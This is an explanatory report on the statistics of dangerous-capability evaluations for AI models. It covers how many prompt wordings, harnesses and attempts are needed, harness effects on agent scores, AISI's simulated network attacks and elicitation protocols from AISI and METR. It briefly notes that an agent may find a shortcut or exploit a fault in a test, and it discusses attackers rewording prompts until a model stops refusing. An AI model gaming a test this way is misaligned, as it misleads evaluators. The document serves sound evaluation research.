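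There are far too many possible prompts to test them all, so the method starts with a reference model that is fairly cheap to run. The evaluator runs the whole test on it with 100 random prompts and treats the average of the 100 scores as the true score. The evaluator then draws many smaller samples from the 100 and looks for the smallest sample size whose average is almost always within one point of the true score. The other models are tested with that number of prompts.

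Lior and colleagues tried this on five models and three general tests: GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions; SimpleQA, which has short factual questions that the model answers in its own words; and 5,700 questions from MMLU. Every prompt had five worked examples. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU, which are multiple-choice, they varied the instructions, the order and labels of the answer options, and the characters separating the options. On SimpleQA, they varied the instructions, the selection and order of the worked examples, and whether the prompt contained the markers "Question:" and "Answer:".

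They plot the required sample sizes without printing the numbers, but we can estimate them from the means and variances they publish. If the standard deviation between prompts is σ and the acceptable error is ε, an evaluator needs about

*n* = (1.645σ/ε)²

prompts, where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that gives 90% probability. The table shows each model's average score in per cent, the standard deviation between prompts in brackets, and the resulting number of prompts for an error of one point. The published variances are rounded, so the small counts are very approximate.

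| Model | GPQA-Diamond | Prompts | SimpleQA | Prompts | MMLU | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 (3.0) | 24 | 47 (1.7) | 8 | 85 (under 0.7) | 1–2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38 (3.2) | 27 | 27 (1.0) | 3 | 79 (1.4) | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 (7.1) | 138 | 37 (1.4) | 5 | 75 (5.6) | 84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 (2.0) | 11 | 37 (7.0) | 133 | 86 (under 0.7) | 1–2 |
| Grok-3 | 47 (1.7) | 8 | 43 (1.4) | 5 | 86 (1.0) | 3 |

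Lior and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B as the reference model and found that the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which is even cheaper to run, gave a safe upper limit on the number of prompts the larger model needs. But an estimate from a reference model can be far too low for another company's model. On SimpleQA, Llama needs about three prompts and Claude more than 130. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek needs about five times as many as Llama.

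DeepSeek's average scores are low in the two cases where its standard deviations are large. A few prompts that led the model to answer in the wrong format could produce this pattern, as the faulty MMLU wording did. If so, checking the replies would help more than adding prompts.

The method also underestimates how many prompts are needed for a model that varies this much. It compares each sample with the average of the 100 prompts the sample was drawn from, so a sample of all 100 always matches perfectly and the estimate can never exceed 100. For DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond, it would give roughly 60 prompts when about 138 are needed.

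The variation in the SimpleQA results comes mostly from the choice of questions. Lior and colleagues drew a new set of 1,000 questions from about 4,000 each time they changed the prompt. That alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points, which is nearly all of the variation for every model except Claude. SimpleQA is the only one of the three tests on which they changed the worked examples, and changing the examples and wording together seems to have had very little effect for four of the five models.

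Test length matters too. When a new prompt changes a few answers at random, the changes largely cancel out over MMLU's 5,700 questions but not over GPQA-Diamond's 198. This may be one reason most of the models need more prompts on GPQA-Diamond, though Lior and colleagues say they did not investigate the effect of test length. Dangerous-capability tests are usually closer in size to GPQA-Diamond.

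Aiming for a one-point error is also too strict for a short test. With 198 questions and a score near 40%, the choice of questions alone causes a standard error of about 3.5 points. If Llama's score is used to estimate its performance on similar questions, the total standard error would be about 3.5 points with 27 prompts and about 3.8 with four. The other 23 prompts would be worth running only if the evaluator cared about the score on these particular 198 questions. Lior and colleagues spent $420 running the full 100 prompts on Llama, and $60 to $100 on each of the four commercial services they used for the other large models.

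### Estimating the spread over 100 templates

An average doesn't show how low the score falls under an unfavorable prompt. In 2024, *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* introduced PromptEval, a method for estimating the whole distribution of scores over a large set of prompt templates, which are prompts with a gap for the question.

Suppose a test has 250 questions and the evaluator has 100 templates. Testing every combination would take 25,000 calls. With only 200 calls, each template gets two questions, so its raw score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. These raw scores would vary widely even if all the templates were equally good.

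PromptEval reduces this problem by estimating how hard each question is from the answers under all the templates. It assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ measures how helpful the template is and β measures how difficult the question is. This is the Rasch model, with templates in the place of people. If a template got both of its questions wrong but they were very hard, the method doesn't mark it down much. Better versions also use the text of the templates, so that similar templates get similar estimates.

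The evaluator spreads the calls evenly over templates and questions, fits the model, and uses it to predict the remaining answers. The real and predicted answers together give a score for each template, and the 100 scores form the distribution.

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* tested PromptEval on data from 15 open models that had answered all of MMLU under 100 templates. Each of the 57 subjects was analysed separately, so 200 calls covered 0.81% of the question-template combinations for an average subject. With 200 calls, the more advanced versions of PromptEval could estimate the median score well, but they needed more to estimate scores for very good and very bad templates. Overall, the paper estimates that an accurate distribution takes two to four times as many calls as an ordinary evaluation with one prompt.

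In the full data, average scores across all 57 subjects varied little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. Within a single subject, the best and worst of the 100 templates typically differed by about 10 points. The range of 100 draws from a bell curve is about five standard deviations, so this suggests a standard deviation of around two points, some of it due to chance. No template worked well across models in general, so an evaluator can't choose a template that works well on an old model and expect it to work well on the next.

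Templates affected rankings more when they were instructions for a judge. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared answers from four models of similar ability under 100 versions of its instructions, and the models' ranking changed in 36% of those versions.

PromptEval doesn't calculate how many templates are necessary. The evaluator has to supply the templates, and the paper leaves open how to choose them. The method also assumes that a good template helps on every question, so it can't detect a wording that helps on some questions and hurts on others. An evaluator who needs only the average can get it directly by using a fresh prompt for every item. PromptEval is most useful when the evaluator wants to know whether some reasonable wordings would have produced a different verdict.

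### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers having different goals. Noël wants to rank a few models reliably, while Lior and colleagues want to estimate one model's average score to within a point. Ranking nearly equal models may take dozens of prompts, even when each model's score is already precise enough to compare with a threshold.

To make the results about scores easier to compare, the table uses the formula above to estimate, for each one, how many prompts would keep the error from prompts within one point with 90% probability. Only the last row, from Meta's test on human pathogens, comes from a dangerous-capability evaluation.

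| Test and prompts | Standard deviation between prompts, in points | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four wordings (Messing) | 0.7 | 1–2 |
| One MMLU subject, 100 templates (*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*) | 2.0 | 11 |
| GPQA-Diamond, five models (Lior and colleagues) | 1.7 to 7.1 | 8 to 138 |
| HPCT, six system prompts (Meta) | 1.8 | 9 |

The number of prompts needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. DeepSeek's scores on GPQA-Diamond have about four times the standard deviation of Grok's, so DeepSeek needs about 17 times as many prompts. The number also falls with the square of the acceptable margin of error. Raising the margin from one point to three cuts every number in the table to a ninth, and HPCT then needs only one prompt.

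The prompts also vary more in some studies than in others. Two of the rows involve MMLU, but one comes from four careful wordings averaged over several subjects, and the other from 100 templates on one subject at a time. The descriptions used to build probes differ far more, since they tell the model that it is in different situations. More varied prompts usually produce a larger wording component, so more of them are needed. An evaluator who wants to know what users could get from a model may need a wider range of prompts than one who only wants to know whether a colleague's instructions would have given the same score.

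Sometimes the prompts set different tasks. The wording component then measures a mixture of tasks, and no number of prompts will make the average meaningful. The fifth MMLU wording had this effect on a test where wording otherwise hardly mattered.

### Borrowing a number for a dangerous-capability evaluation

Nobody seems to have published a generalizability study of a dangerous-capability evaluation, so an evaluator who wants to justify using five or ten prompts has to rely on a figure from another kind of test. The studies give little reason to think that figure will transfer. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated number of prompts needed ranges from 8 to 138 between models that took the same test with the same kinds of prompts. It could easily change as much between a general science test and a virology test, where a suspicious-sounding instruction may also cause refusals.

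HPCT is a better starting point because it is a dangerous-capability test. But it used only six prompts, so the true standard deviation may be between 1.1 and 4.4 points. Keeping the error to one point could therefore take from 4 to about 50 prompts, and keeping it to three points could take from 1 to 6.

Some of the advice from these studies is safer to apply to other evaluations than the numbers are. Repeating a question in the same wording was a poor use of model calls on both AILuminate and MMLU. Messing also found in one of his tests that a small pilot led to the same broad design advice as a study eight times as large, so an evaluator may be able to learn what matters on a new test without running every combination.

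Companies may already have much of the data. Meta presumably asked its model the same questions under each of the six system prompts. If it published the answers to each question, outsiders could estimate how much the wording shifts the overall score and how much it only changes which questions the model gets right.

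## Does the method carry over to agents that use tools?

Many dangerous-capability evaluations, especially in cyber, test an *agent*, a model that works through a task by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones. The agent starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours.

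An evaluator can ask a model hundreds of questions in an afternoon, but AISI has only two of these simulated networks, and a single run can use up to 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a set-up with five runs at The Last Ones, with progress scored at nine milestones. AISI gave some older models 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens, but only five of up to 100 million.

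An agent also needs a scaffold, usually called a *harness* in these tests, which plays the role that wording and worked examples play in a question test. Messing treats harnesses as prompt variants in his variance model, so the algebra of generalizability theory still applies with little change. But a harness can also change what a model can do, for example by giving it a better memory, while rewording the instructions rarely does.

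### One model, two scores

The choice of harness can make a large difference to a current model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC-AGI-3 is a general test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and it doesn't measure a dangerous capability.

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. The Provider Adapter run scored higher and cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its result at maximum reasoning in the Standard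 harness.

News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Sol would also have done better in a harness like the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that enabling retained reasoning and compression tripled Sol's scores.

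Averaging Astra's two scores would make little sense, because the two harnesses differ in a known way that affects what the model can remember. Two harnesses are also too few to estimate how much scores vary across harnesses in general. If we treated them as random draws, the estimated standard deviation between harnesses would be 26 points, with a 95% range from 12 points to over 800. It is better here to treat harness as a fixed facet and report a separate score for each one.

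### Ranking models or ranking systems

The same data can rank agents reliably but rank the models inside them unreliably. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied generalizability theory to 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. Nine benchmarks came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model) and 13 harnesses. The other 13 came from the Harbor Index, which has too few tasks per benchmark for separate estimates, so they used it only to check the pooled results.

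The table gives their relative coefficients for the nine leaderboard benchmarks, none of which measures a dangerous capability. A "system" is one model in one harness.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
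| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
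| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Every benchmark ranks systems reliably, with coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994. The coefficients for ranking the underlying models range from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise them by at most 0.097. Online-Mind2Web is the least reliable benchmark for ranking models, even though it has 300 tasks, more than most dangerous-capability tests.

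### The formula term by term

Each run either succeeds or fails, so Hardy and colleagues use a Bayesian logistic mixed model. For *n*_i tasks and *n*_h harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models is

Eρ² = σ²_m/(σ²_m + σ²_mi/*n*_i + σ²_mh/*n*_h + σ²_mih/(*n*_i*n*_h))

- σ²_m is the variance between models, averaged over all tasks and harnesses. The ranking is supposed to reflect this.
- σ²_mi arises because some models do better on particular tasks. More tasks reduce it.
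- σ²_mh arises because some models work better in particular harnesses. Only more harnesses reduce it.
- σ²_mih combines the effects of particular model, task and harness combinations with the chance in a single run, because most combinations have only one run. The logistic model sets this term at π²/3, or 3.29.

With unlimited tasks, the second and fourth terms of the denominator go to zero, but σ²_mh/*n*_h remains and limits reliability. Using a single wording limits the reliability of a question test in the same way.

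The general effect of a harness, σ²_h, is missing because a harness that helps every model equally doesn't change the ranking. This holds only if all the models run in the same harnesses. On this leaderboard, 12 of the 54 models ran in only one harness, so a published ranking may also reflect which harnesses each model ran in.

For ranking systems, the formula becomes

Eρ² = (σ²_m + σ²_h + σ²_mh)/(σ²_m + σ²_h + σ²_mh + (σ²_mi + σ²_hi + σ²_mih)/*n*_i)

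The numerator now includes the harness terms, because an advantage from a well-matched harness is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Adding tasks reduces every remaining source of error, so 33 tasks are enough for a coefficient above 0.9.

A company that releases a coding assistant with a built-in harness can reasonably make a claim about that system. But if outsiders can run the model in their own harnesses, that claim doesn't cover the systems they will use.

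### More harnesses or more tasks?

Hardy and colleagues also fitted one model to all nine benchmarks, with added terms for models that do well on a particular benchmark. Squaring their average estimates of the standard deviations gives variances of 0.61 between models, 0.27 for model by benchmark, 0.13 for model by harness, 0.30 for model by benchmark by harness, and 0.77 for model by task. With the residual variance of 3.29, these give the following rough projections.

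| Design | Runs per model | Reliability for ranking models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 benchmark, 100 tasks, 1 harness | 100 | 0.45 |
| 1 benchmark, 10,000 tasks, 1 harness | 10,000 | 0.46 |
| 1 benchmark, 100 tasks, 3 harnesses | 300 | 0.58 |
| 9 benchmarks, 11 tasks each, 1 harness | 99 | 0.72 |
| 9 benchmarks, 11 tasks each, 3 harnesses | 297 | 0.86 |

Using a hundred times as many tasks raises reliability by 0.01, while adding two harnesses raises it by 0.13. Spreading the tasks over nine benchmarks raises it even more without adding runs. Hardy and colleagues themselves project that this change would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

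Pooling different kinds of tasks helps only if the claim is about agents in general. An evaluator of cyber capabilities can't make a verdict more reliable by adding customer-service tasks, because that changes what the score measures. Testing on several different simulated networks could make the verdict more reliable, but they are expensive to build.

The choice of harness affects results on individual tasks as well as total scores. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on a given task depends more on how well the task suits the harness than on how well it suits the model. A model may therefore complete a step with one harness that it can't complete with another, even if its total scores with the two are similar.

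Some of these estimates are very uncertain. One measure is how similarly two randomly chosen harnesses would rank the models on the same tasks. On Online-Mind2Web it is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The interval is wide because that benchmark has only two harnesses. Most benchmarks also pair a general-purpose harness with one built for the test, and these may differ more than two harnesses that a careful evaluator would consider interchangeable. The models are also often similar in ability, which lowers any ranking coefficient.

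For a threshold, the absolute coefficient matters more. Hardy and colleagues find it lower on all nine benchmarks and near zero on several, and they conclude that the data can't support reliable absolute scores. Their prior probably explains much of why the coefficients are so low. The scores range from 0 to 1, but the prior gives a 39% chance to a standard deviation above 2.5, or 250 percentage points, and two or three harnesses are too few to correct it. On GAIA, the harness accounts for 47% of the variance in the analysis with this prior but only 4% in their REML analysis of the same data. They are still right that a stable ranking doesn't guarantee a stable score, but the near-zero coefficients are weak evidence of how unstable the scores are.

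### Terminal-Bench and the cost of a harness

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a general test of 89 tasks at a computer's command line. Its published confidence intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses. When he also included variation from the choice of tasks and from the interaction between model and harness, which has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

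The interaction alone gives the difference between two models a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2 = 4.9 points, so a lead of less than about 10 points in one harness might disappear in another. But two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. With equal standard errors, the difference is significant once the scores are 2.8 standard errors apart, while the intervals overlap until they are 3.9 apart. Neighbours on a list of 17 are likely to have similar scores, and the reanalysis gives no reason to think that the top and bottom models would change places.

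Researchers disagree about how much the harness affects results on such tests. *How good is your harness?* finds that choosing the best harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 improves scores about as much as choosing the best model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from a related benchmark. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

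Differences in how much time and how many tokens harnesses use may explain much of the disagreement. An inefficient harness has little effect on the score if the agent has ample time and tokens, but lowers it if either runs out. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that moving an OpenAI model from one harness to another lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget per task eliminated the difference. Hardware can also affect scores. Anthropic found that scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, rose by 1.54 points when agents had five times as much memory.

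AISI's cyber tests show that a token limit can lower an agent's score in a dangerous-capability evaluation. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and without the limit it also solved the sixth every time. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, and acknowledges that the limit and its simple harness understate what the models can do. Its published ranges come from resampling tasks and runs, so they don't reflect how results would change with a different harness or token limit.

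Faulty tasks can also change whether an agent reaches a fixed score threshold without changing the ranking much. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the order of 19 agents hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958).

### What ten attempts can support

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. If each version's attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the exact 95% confidence intervals are 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the newer one.

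These counts don't establish that the newer version is better, though it may well be. If both versions had a success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three completions would still occur about 26% of the time. Measuring a rate near 50% to within 10 points would take about 96 attempts, or up to 9.6 billion tokens for one model on one network.

A threshold on the success rate is therefore hard to apply. In Gekker and colleagues' example, the threshold is 10%. Six successes in ten attempts clearly exceed it, but three don't, because a model with a success rate of exactly 10% would succeed at least three times in about 7% of such tests.

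A single success can show that the model is able to do the task. Unlike a multiple-choice question, a 32-step network attack can't be completed by guessing, so one genuine completion shows that the model has the capability in that harness and on that network. The evaluator still has to read the record of the run, in case the agent found a shortcut or exploited a fault in the test. The success rate remains very uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

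The success rate matters less when an attacker can retry unnoticed. With a 10% chance of success each time, an attacker has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Meta's rule that one success in ten attempts counts is based on the same reasoning. But a failed attack on a real company may alert its defenders, whereas AISI's test network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, but that the test can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

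Ten failures are much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than one success is that it has it. A model with a 10% success rate fails ten times in a row 35% of the time, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26% (a one-sided 95% limit). A model may also fail for a reason unrelated to the dangerous capability being tested. Mythos Preview at first failed on AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result showed little about its ability to attack the equipment. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

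Partial credit gets more information from each expensive run. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that test. But the steps aren't 32 independent items, because an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the later ones. They also all belong to one network, so more attempts at The Last Ones can't show how the rate would change on a different network.

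The wording of an agent's instructions is easier to vary than its harness. An evaluator who plans ten attempts can word the instructions differently in each with almost no extra work, so the average covers ten wordings instead of one. The evaluator could also split the attempts among several harnesses, but each harness has to work properly first, or the average will include failures caused by faulty software.

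## Should the verdict rest on the average prompt or the best one?

An average over ten wordings shows how a model performs with a typical prompt, but someone who wants help with a weapon can try one wording after another, keep the one that works best and pass it on. Suppose a model scores 56% on average and 64% under one wording, and the threshold is 62%. The average puts the model below the threshold, but anyone who knows that wording seems to have a model above it.

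This objection is strong. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better prompts, tools and similar techniques improved performance by the same amount as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that a model's results with a prompt that suits it badly show little about what it could do with a suitable one.

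But the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, and how high it gets depends on how many prompts the evaluator tried.

### The best of ten

Suppose the true scores of different wordings have a standard deviation of 4 points around the model's average, and the chance error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 3 points. The variances add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of ten wordings will appear, on average, 1.54 × 5 = 7.7 points above the model's average.

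Part of that lead is luck. Only 64% (16/25) of the variance in measured scores comes from the wordings themselves, so on average 64% of the lead is real, and the winning wording's true score is about 4.9 points above the average. In the example, the evaluator would measure about 64% and report the model as above the threshold, although the wording's true score is about 61%.

| Wordings tried | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead | True lead of the best wording tried |
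|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 10.4 | 13.0 |

The last column is higher than the one before it because chance error often makes the evaluator pick the wrong wording. All the leads keep growing with the number of wordings because a bell curve has no upper limit. Real wordings probably have one, but an evaluator who has tried ten can't tell where it is.

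Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) traces the idea to auction theory, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The paper, which is about leaderboards, points out that keeping the questions private doesn't reduce this bias, because it comes from sampling noise.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tests the arithmetic on small Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model was shown four of its failures and wrote four new versions of the instructions. The researchers then measured how much of the best version's gain remained on questions not used to choose it. When they used 8 to 256 questions to choose, the share that remained was about what would be expected from the noise.

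Scoring the winning prompt again on fresh questions removes the bias. Rerunning it on the old questions would correct only for chance variation between runs, because the wording may also happen to suit those questions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that choosing a prompt by its score is enough to make that score too high, even though the model learns nothing during the search.

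A short test has few questions to hold out. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes SIREN, a method that repeatedly splits the same questions and scores the chosen prompt on the held-out parts. In one comparison across four budgets, SIREN's average error stayed below 0.1 points.

Even without bias, a verdict from the best prompt is harder to repeat than one from the average. If many teams each tried ten wordings of their own, the true scores of the wordings they picked as best would have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, compared with 1.3 points for the averages of their ten wordings.

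### Which score fits which threat?

The evaluator can choose between at least four scores. The second column continues the example and shows how far each lies above the average.

| Score | Points above average | Threat it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over wordings | 0 | Users who can't check the answers, or tasks with many steps |
| 90th percentile of wordings | 5.1 | Many users with prompts of their own, a few of them lucky |
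| Best prompt found with a stated effort | 4.9 for ten wordings, after rescoring | A skilled group that tests its prompts first |
| Success in any of *k* attempts | Depends on the questions | Attackers who can see success and retry unnoticed |

The average score across prompts suits a novice who asks for help with a laboratory procedure and follows the first answer. A novice may well try several prompts, but can't tell which answer is right.

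A high quantile suits a model with very many users, where the evaluator may worry about the tenth of them whose prompts happen to work best. Unlike the maximum, the 90th percentile doesn't rise as the evaluator tries more wordings; the extra wordings only make the estimate more precise. The evaluator still has to remove the measurement error, with a method such as PromptEval. In this example, the 90th percentile would be 6.4 points above the average if taken from the raw scores, instead of 5.1 with the error removed.

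To find the best prompt, an attacker needs questions with known answers, or some other way to compare prompts. A state weapons programme has experts who can make that comparison. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, in expertise at writing prompts and judging results, and in computing power. The evaluator can therefore base the time and expertise spent searching for prompts on the actor, perhaps a few hours and no specialist for a lone amateur, and several weeks with virologists for a state.

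Refusals are an exception, because anyone can see that a model has refused and try another wording. An evaluator should assume that even a novice will search for a prompt the model doesn't refuse.

Counting a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds makes sense for a cyberattack, where the attacker finds out at once whether the code works. According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the main statistic in its pre-deployment tests is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The same count is useless for multiple choice, because a model that guesses at random among four options each time would get 76% of the questions right at least once in five attempts.

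The network recommends mean accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. For a dangerous capability, the worst case is a score near the top of the range.

### The best wording for each question

So far the attacker has looked for one wording that works well across the whole test. An attacker could also reword each question separately, and that can make a much bigger difference.

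Two models could both score 50% under every wording of the questions. The first answers the same half of the questions correctly every time. The second answers every question correctly under half of the wordings, but which wordings work varies from question to question. Both models score 50% on average and 50% under their best single wording. But an attacker who tries five wordings of each question would get a correct answer from the first model on 50% of the questions and from the second on 97%.

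Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measure this difference. They define a question's *accessibility* as the share of its wordings that the model answers correctly, and call the full set of these shares the model's *accessibility profile*. If *A* is the accessibility of one question, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* randomly chosen wordings is

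1 − (1 − *A*)^*k*

and the chance that all *k* answers are correct is *A*^*k*. Averaged over the questions, these give two scores, Access@k and Reliable@k.

The researchers tested more than 20 models on six general benchmarks, none of them a dangerous-capability evaluation. One language model reworded the questions, and two others checked that the meaning had stayed the same. Human annotators agreed with these checks in 97–98% of cases. Most questions had seven to ten wordings.

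Many questions were "brittle", meaning that a model answered them correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. For the median model, the brittle share was 55% on TruthfulQA, 37% on MMLU and 20–24% on the two mathematics tests and a test of tool use. It was only 6% on SimpleQA, where most models got most questions wrong whatever the wording. Some of the brittleness on MMLU must come from guessing, since a model that guesses afresh each time will sometimes be right by chance.

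When two models had similar averages, the choice of score often decided which one looked better. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models with nearly the same mean accessibility. In 53% of these pairs, one model was ahead when a single success in five wordings was enough, and the other was ahead when all five had to succeed. On MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost identical averages, but LLaMA-3.1 was 9.3 points ahead when one success was enough and 10.0 points behind when all five were required.

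Reasoning before answering did not always make models more consistent across prompt wordings. When the researchers switched on reasoning in six sizes of Qwen3, accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.0 points on average, but the share of questions answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points. On school mathematics problems, reasoning made all six models more consistent.

Faghih and colleagues also tested whether varying a prompt's wording helps more than repeating the same prompt. They gave four models five attempts at each question. Using five wordings instead of one raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 points, and the gain was statistically significant in 11 of 12 comparisons. So an evaluator who gives a model ten attempts with the same instructions, as Meta did on its cyber challenges, may miss successes that an attacker would get by rewording the instructions.

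In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models and similarly found that a single prompt template was rarely the best or the worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variability in results on individual questions came from the interaction between template and question. This matters more to an attacker with one particular question than to a verdict about the total score.

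### How AISI and METR search

A score for the best prompt means little unless readers know how hard the evaluator searched for it. AISI has written a checklist to make such searches more consistent. Under it, the evaluator first establishes a baseline score, decides how to analyse the results and runs a small pilot. The evaluator must also keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used for the final score, and consider whether the two sets differ in kind.

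The evaluator then looks for egregious failures and fixes them, checks that the model is using its tools properly, and tries the prompting techniques that could help, including step-by-step reasoning. Finally, AISI's researchers report the results in a common format, including what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. AISI regards the more intuitive parts of this work as still-developing norms.

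Evaluators could search for better techniques indefinitely, so the report should state how far they searched. The network asks evaluators to record the settings they discarded as well as the ones they kept. For agents, the record should also give the compute limit.

Most of the techniques on AISI's list make a model more capable, whereas replacing one synonym with another does not. An evaluator can therefore first find the best tools and reasoning settings, since a serious attacker would use them too, and then write several wordings for that set-up and average the scores. This gives the average of strong prompts instead of typical ones. The remaining differences between wordings may be small, as Pecher and colleagues found when they gave a small model clear instructions on MMLU.

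METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, published an earlier example protocol that focuses on why an agent fails. Evaluators sort the agent's failures on a set of practice tasks into groups. METR calls failures spurious if they are easy to fix and have little to do with capability, such as refusals or a bug that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators correct these even in the final test, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the task as a success. Other failures reflect real limits, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators try to overcome these on the practice tasks but don't correct them in the final test.

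Some problems fall in between, because a fix that helps on one task hurts on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may make fewer mistakes but run out of budget. Evaluators can correct such failures in the final test or work on them only in practice. At the end, they state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR called these rules informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

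This approach addresses the objection to averaging, since an attacker would fix the spurious failures too. But it can introduce its own selection effect, because rerunning a failed task gives the agent a second chance. If evaluators mistakenly treated every failure as spurious and reran it once, a task with a 30% success rate would appear to have a rate of 51%. They could avoid this by applying the fix to every attempt and rerunning the successes as well.

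METR's protocol averages results over runs rather than counting a single success as enough, partly because a single-success rule gives very unstable results. Another reason is that most of its tasks are routine steps that an agent would have to complete in sequence. An agent that succeeds at each of three steps 10% of the time would complete all three in only about one of a thousand tries. METR accepts that building a bioweapon is different, because one success in many parallel attempts might be enough.

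### Would fine-tuning solve the problem?

One reply to Apollo Research's call for a science of evals suggested that evaluators could avoid prompt sensitivity through moderate *fine-tuning* (further training) on similar questions. This would teach the model what the test requires, so the exact wording would no longer matter much. The argument is plausible, because much of the sensitivity in older studies came from models that misunderstood the task. Apollo answered that some evaluators can prompt a model but can't train it, and that it wasn't sure how well the suggestion would work.

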